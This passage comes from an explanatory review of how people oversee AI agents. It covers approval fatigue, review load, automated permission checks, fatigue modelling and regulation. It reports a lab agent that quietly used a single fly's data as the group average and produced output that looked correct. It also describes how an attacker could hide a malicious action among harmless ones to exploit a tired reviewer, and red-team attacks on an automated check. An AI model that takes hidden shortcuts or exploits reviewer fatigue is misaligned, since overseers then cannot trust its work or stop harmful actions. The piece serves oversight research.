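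The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who gets twice as many changes, each nearly twice as long, has to read about three and a half times as fast to finish in the same hours. In the inspection study by Russell described earlier, people who read three times as fast found less than half as many errors per 100 lines.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about missed faults, since developers reverse a change only when somebody has noticed a problem. The review figures are also ambiguous, because a person who reads a change carefully and has nothing to say leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without reading. Part of the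 decline was also intentional, since the company chose to let some changes skip human review towards the end of the period.

People didn't rush AI-written changes when they did review them. He and colleagues found that, after allowing for author, month and size, these changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from the first human review to approval or closure, and received about 9% more comments. The problem at this company seems to have been how much there was to review, more than indifference to AI-written code.

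Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. About 80% of changes without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than their author, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who seem to be people running many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their changes were therefore already reviewed less often than other people's before the study could detect any use of AI.

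Projects also seem to give AI-assisted changes less scrutiny when the contributor is less familiar with the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes people wrote without AI.

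These studies counted approvals, comments and interruptions. None measured attention directly, and the counts don't show how many dangerous actions got through.

### Errors that look right

People can pay full attention and still miss a fault if the evidence isn't on the screen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary lab work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies. It returned a tidy file with figures inside the permitted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

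When the scientists reviewed the AI system's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, but with another set of flies the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. A scientist who checked only the output had a d′ of zero for this fault, like anyone relying on the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, and concentrating harder on the same figures would not have helped.

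Another task was to label each moment of a walking fly's leg movement as "on the ground" or "in the air". The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks such work in seconds with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. If they don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. Ryo's check would miss this error because the legs on the graph would still alternate.

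Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh mention a test in which a system of five agents had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

The fieldwork shows what kinds of fault can get past a check, but not how often they occur. The laboratory's team also examines agents' work afterwards, not as it happens. Still, these faults resemble the silent ones in *Looks Fine to Me*, which programmers mostly missed. They are less like the failures that aviation and nuclear power guard against, which are easier to see. For example, anyone who looks at an altimeter reading 900 feet over the Everglades can see that something is wrong.

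### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of approval fatigue. The company has an interest in the result, since the piece promotes a feature that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request's text changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

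The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but the people who reach their fiftieth request may include many who click quickly, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. The early result is more striking because testers approved five out of six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. They may have had no reason to care, since the project wasn't theirs, or they may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could be dangerous. Some may not have understood the command, and rest would not help with any of these problems.

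Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is hard to say whether they couldn't see the danger or were reluctant to object. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission requests. If the testers wrongly refused safe commands at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, compared with 2.5 and 0.4 for the inspector in the first section. That would make them both poor at recognising dangerous commands and very reluctant to refuse them. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

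Careful users would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so the 97% approval rate in ordinary use is not by itself a sign that people click by reflex, although Anthropic regards it as one. The comparison with plans is more informative, because people reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands do, but the figure shows that the same users will object when they have something worth thinking about.

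Many people have turned off the approval requests altogether. By June 2026, half of the active users who ran the agent from a command line had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the checks. Security analysts do much the same when they close a whole class of alerts unread.

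### A model of the tiring reviewer

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a system that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review. It reaches 50% at the 50th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

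Turan listed 125 actions that a coding agent might take and judged that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a cut-off went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead. A dangerous action could therefore get through because the model scored it too low or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Lowering the cut-off reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, because the reviewer has more actions to check.

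| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches about 36 of the 83 dangerous actions when shown all 125 actions, and about 48 when shown only the 80 riskiest.

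Turan's result comes from a simulation that assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and Turan says the result follows from that assumption. Any reviewer who gets worse fast enough will do better with fewer reviews. The figures also depend on the order of the list. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula gives a miss rate of just over half under full review, instead of 57%.

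The model also leaves out recovery. Mackworth's observers returned to full efficiency after half an hour's rest, but the reviewer in Turan's model never recovers. If five people reviewed 25 actions each, or one person took a proper rest after every 25, the same formula would predict that they catch everything. The model therefore supports hiring more reviewers as much as it supports asking fewer questions.

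Anthropic's experiment offers a rough check on the curve. Its testers' refusals fell to about 30% of their starting level, fairly close to the 20% for Turan's reviewer. But the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts out catching all of them. If the whole curve is scaled down to start at 17%, the best share to review stays the same, but the reviewer would catch about eight of the 83 dangerous actions at that share and about six when reviewing everything. Choosing the right share matters much less than finding out why people approve most dangerous commands even at the start.

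Turan uses the same formula to show how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, fifty harmless actions produce 44 reviews. The malicious action is then the 45th review, when the reviewer's reliability is 0.6, so it gets through 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26% of harmless actions, the same fifty produce 13 reviews and the reviewer is still fresh. The attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire. That makes the attack harder, but an agent can produce 100 actions quickly.

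### Fewer and better requests

Turan and Anthropic both want agents to ask people less often, much as control-room engineers try to remove needless alarms. Anthropic says permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Two hundred decisions in eight hours is one every 2.4 minutes, close to the alarm rate that EEMUA 191 describes as probably too demanding. The comparison is loose, because some requests take a second to judge and others need investigation.

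A plant's alarms stay the same long enough for engineers to go through them one by one. Nobody can list every command an AI agent might write, so software has to judge each one as it comes. Turan found that a language model did this badly on difficult cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send almost every safe one for review as well, and a stronger model did only slightly better.

One reason is that people may not agree on what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions three times, posing as a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-following reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were simulated, so the figure is weak evidence about real teams, but the disputed cases are familiar. Installing a software package or putting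 a new version on a test server may be routine in one company and forbidden in another.

He and colleagues suggest a simpler step that doesn't depend on a risk score. A company should decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. This resembles openly suppressing an alert rather than having everyone quietly ignore it. They base the advice on what went wrong at one company and have not tested it.

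Passi and Singh argue that designers should show users the few signs that matter for the task instead of a scrolling log of everything. Ryo's graph of the fly's legs is a good example. It took a biologist to know that the legs should alternate, so the company that builds the agent probably can't supply such signs for every field.

### Rotation and duty limits

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. No trial has tested either measure on people who oversee AI. The case for rotation rests on older experiments such as Mackworth's.

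Rotating the people who monitor is harder with AI agents than with radar. A colleague who takes over doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do or what it has already tried. The manual operators Bainbridge described could come in early to learn the state of the plant, but an agent may change a dozen files while the new person is catching up.

Limits on hours may also be poorly suited to people overseeing AI agents. Nuclear rules count hours because an operator's workload is fairly steady, but one engineer may approve ten requests in an hour and another a hundred. If Anthropic's results reflect fatigue at all, it is linked to the number of requests. A limit on consecutive approvals would match the workload more closely, though nobody has established what that limit should be. Hours still matter for sleep, and someone who leaves agents running overnight may go to bed expecting trouble,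 as the ships' engineers on call did.

Some teams avoid the problem by changing when people check. Anthropic reports that Nuro, one of its customers, has agents work through the night and return finished code changes for review in the morning. Reviewers can then inspect the work at their own pace instead of monitoring it continuously, and people who read mammograms at their own pace kept performing well for two hours. This suits work that reviewers can reject without having to undo anything, but it doesn't help if an agent runs a command overnight that deletes a production database.

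### Planted faults and feedback

Anthropic's experiment shows that a company can plant dangerous permission requests at little risk, much as airports plant pictures of weapons in baggage scans. Anthropic used the method once, to compare people with its product, and did not report using it to keep anyone alert. Routine use could give reviewers the same practice and feedback that baggage screeners get. The company could also measure how often each reviewer catches the planted requests, though an accurate rate would require about as many tests per reviewer as it does per screener.

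Choosing which faults to plant is the hard part. Pistols look much the same from year to year, but agents and their mistakes change every few months. Planting crude commands would train reviewers to look for crude commands, and a reviewer who caught every one could still accept the analysis with the single fly. Checking whether a reviewer understands an agent's reasoning takes an expert, and probably a new test for each task.

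Feedback has the same limitation. Someone who wrongly approves a command often sees nothing happen, and someone who accepts a subtly wrong analysis may never find out. Software teams learn about some faults when they have to reverse a change, but usually long after the review. Feedback may have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, but it did not help Robison and colleagues' most selective group of students, so a weekly approval score may not help experienced engineers much.

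### Reporting failures

Passi and Singh want organisations that use AI agents to set clear procedures for reporting failures, as aviation has done, and to give overseers enough time, training and authority to act on what they find. They worry that users will become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that someone else's design made likely. A user who expects to be blamed for a bad approval has little reason to report one that did no harm.

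AI companies already learn a lot without user reports. Anthropic knows how often people refuse requests and roughly why they interrupt, whereas an airline in 1976 didn't know how many pilots misread a display. But logs don't record what people nearly did. If a user approves a command, notices the danger and repairs the damage by hand, the log may show only an approval followed by ordinary work. For privacy reasons, Anthropic also can't read the sessions itself and relies on Claude to categorize them. A short note from the user would be better evidence.

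It is as hard to tell whether such reports make agents safer as it was in aviation, and product changes add to the difficulty. If reports of deleted files fall by half after an update, the new version may be better, or people may have switched to a mode where they no longer see the deletions.

### Evaluators from outside

Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents insist on access to incident records and on independent review. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test its automated check. Apollo spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic the ones that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those that the earlier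 version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Holding back the second set is the important part of the design, because a company that sees every test can fix those failures and learn nothing about the rest. Similarly, a screener can learn to recognise the airport's library of pictures.

Apollo's role was still quite different from a resident inspector's at a nuclear plant. It tested a product for two weeks at the company's invitation, and the company published the results. An evaluator who was embedded in an AI company all year and answered to a regulator could check things that attack tests don't cover, such as whether the people assigned to watch alerts were awake, or how many alerts they had closed unread. Peach Bottom showed, however, that inspectors can miss such problems even when they are on site.

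Tests of AI systems also go out of date quickly, while an inspector's knowledge of a reactor lasts for years. Anthropic had another company, Trajectory Labs, compare Anthropic's agent with OpenAI's, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. When Anthropic published the comparison three weeks later, it added that OpenAI had just released a new version that could change the results.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

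Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents for long enough weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand over the work get less practice in looking for evidence and spotting what is abnormal. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the knowledge to check its work.

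They also argue that the damage could spread in a loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If worn-down overseers approve bad work and developers train on those approvals, the next model may produce more of the kind of work that tired people approve.

The argument combines three processes that take very different lengths of time. Approval fatigue can set in within a session, misplaced trust builds up over weeks or months of good results, and loss of skill may take years. The evidence is strongest for the first two. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research in other fields, users' own accounts and early studies. One of these studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system, but this doesn't show that an engineer has become worse at catching faults.

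Some results conflict with this. The airline pilots described earlier kept their manual skills better than their ability to keep track of the flight. *Looks Fine to Me* found no measurable difference from experience with AI agents, but the study was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A convincing test would follow the same engineers for several years and give them similar planted faults each year.

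Nobody has measured hypervigilance in people who oversee AI. The records mostly show them checking too little, but the engineer with many Claudes and the workers in the "brain fry" survey describe strain. Some people may therefore be struggling to keep up while others have stopped checking, perhaps on the same team.

Mitchell and colleagues, like Passi and Singh, want developers to build pauses into agents where the user has to stop and think. Developers can do this and still follow Turan's advice to ask less often. Replacing a hundred small requests with three decisions about the plan adds friction where people seem willing to think and removes it where they don't.

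### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so it leaves out most coding assistants. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also remain alert to automation bias. The duty does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

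The abilities on this list are sensible, but the law doesn't describe the conditions under which people can exercise them. Article 14 sets no numerical limits on hours and breaks like those in nuclear power and air traffic control, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Alertness to automation bias is the weakest item, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

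In its February study, Anthropic argued against rules that require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this, because approvals slow its product down, but its later experiment supports the argument, at least for the kind of approvals it tested. An organisation could have a person approve every command and keep a perfect record of the approvals, yet still let most of the dangerous commands through.

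A regulator could check whether oversight works by asking for the share of planted faults that overseers catch and their false-alarm rate. The extra time before the rules apply would be enough to find out which faults to plant.

### Handing the monitoring to automated checks

If people catch so little, software could do most of the watching. Anthropic made this its standard arrangement for many Claude Code users in August 2026. An automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company tested it on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to people. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From the published totals, the results break down as follows:

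| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person working alongside the check would have added almost nothing. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people also tended to miss the commands that the check missed. The testers refused only six of the commands the check allowed, so the difference could be partly luck, but it fits the earlier point that two checkers often miss the same faults.

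The comparison favours the software in some ways. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked nearly everything would also score well. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the feature, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, which suggests that the check is more selective than that, though some of those actions may have been harmless. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and people miss commands like these when they don't read them, whereas the software reads every command. Turan's language model, which was given mostly difficult and ambiguous actions, could not safely decide on its own.

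Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But people chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In Trajectory Labs' tests, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's recent models with the check on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards at all, so there was almost nothing for the check to prevent.

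More automation also means more actions to check. If an agent runs 10,000 commands and 100 are dangerous, people who catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones let 86 through, while the automated check lets 11 through. If users respond by running six times as many commands, the check lets 66 through, which erases most of the improvement. Anthropic promotes longer unattended work as one of the feature's main benefits.

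Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The cases that the software couldn't settle, or that would do the most harm, therefore go to someone who hasn't been following the work. Bainbridge described a similar problem, as did the investigators of the Tempe crash.

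The check also screens only for dangerous actions. When the agent in the biology laboratory used one fly to represent the rest, it didn't delete a file, leak a secret or touch anyone else's computer. None of its steps were the kind that such a check is meant to block, and the error was discovered only because someone who knew how to measure flies reviewed the work.
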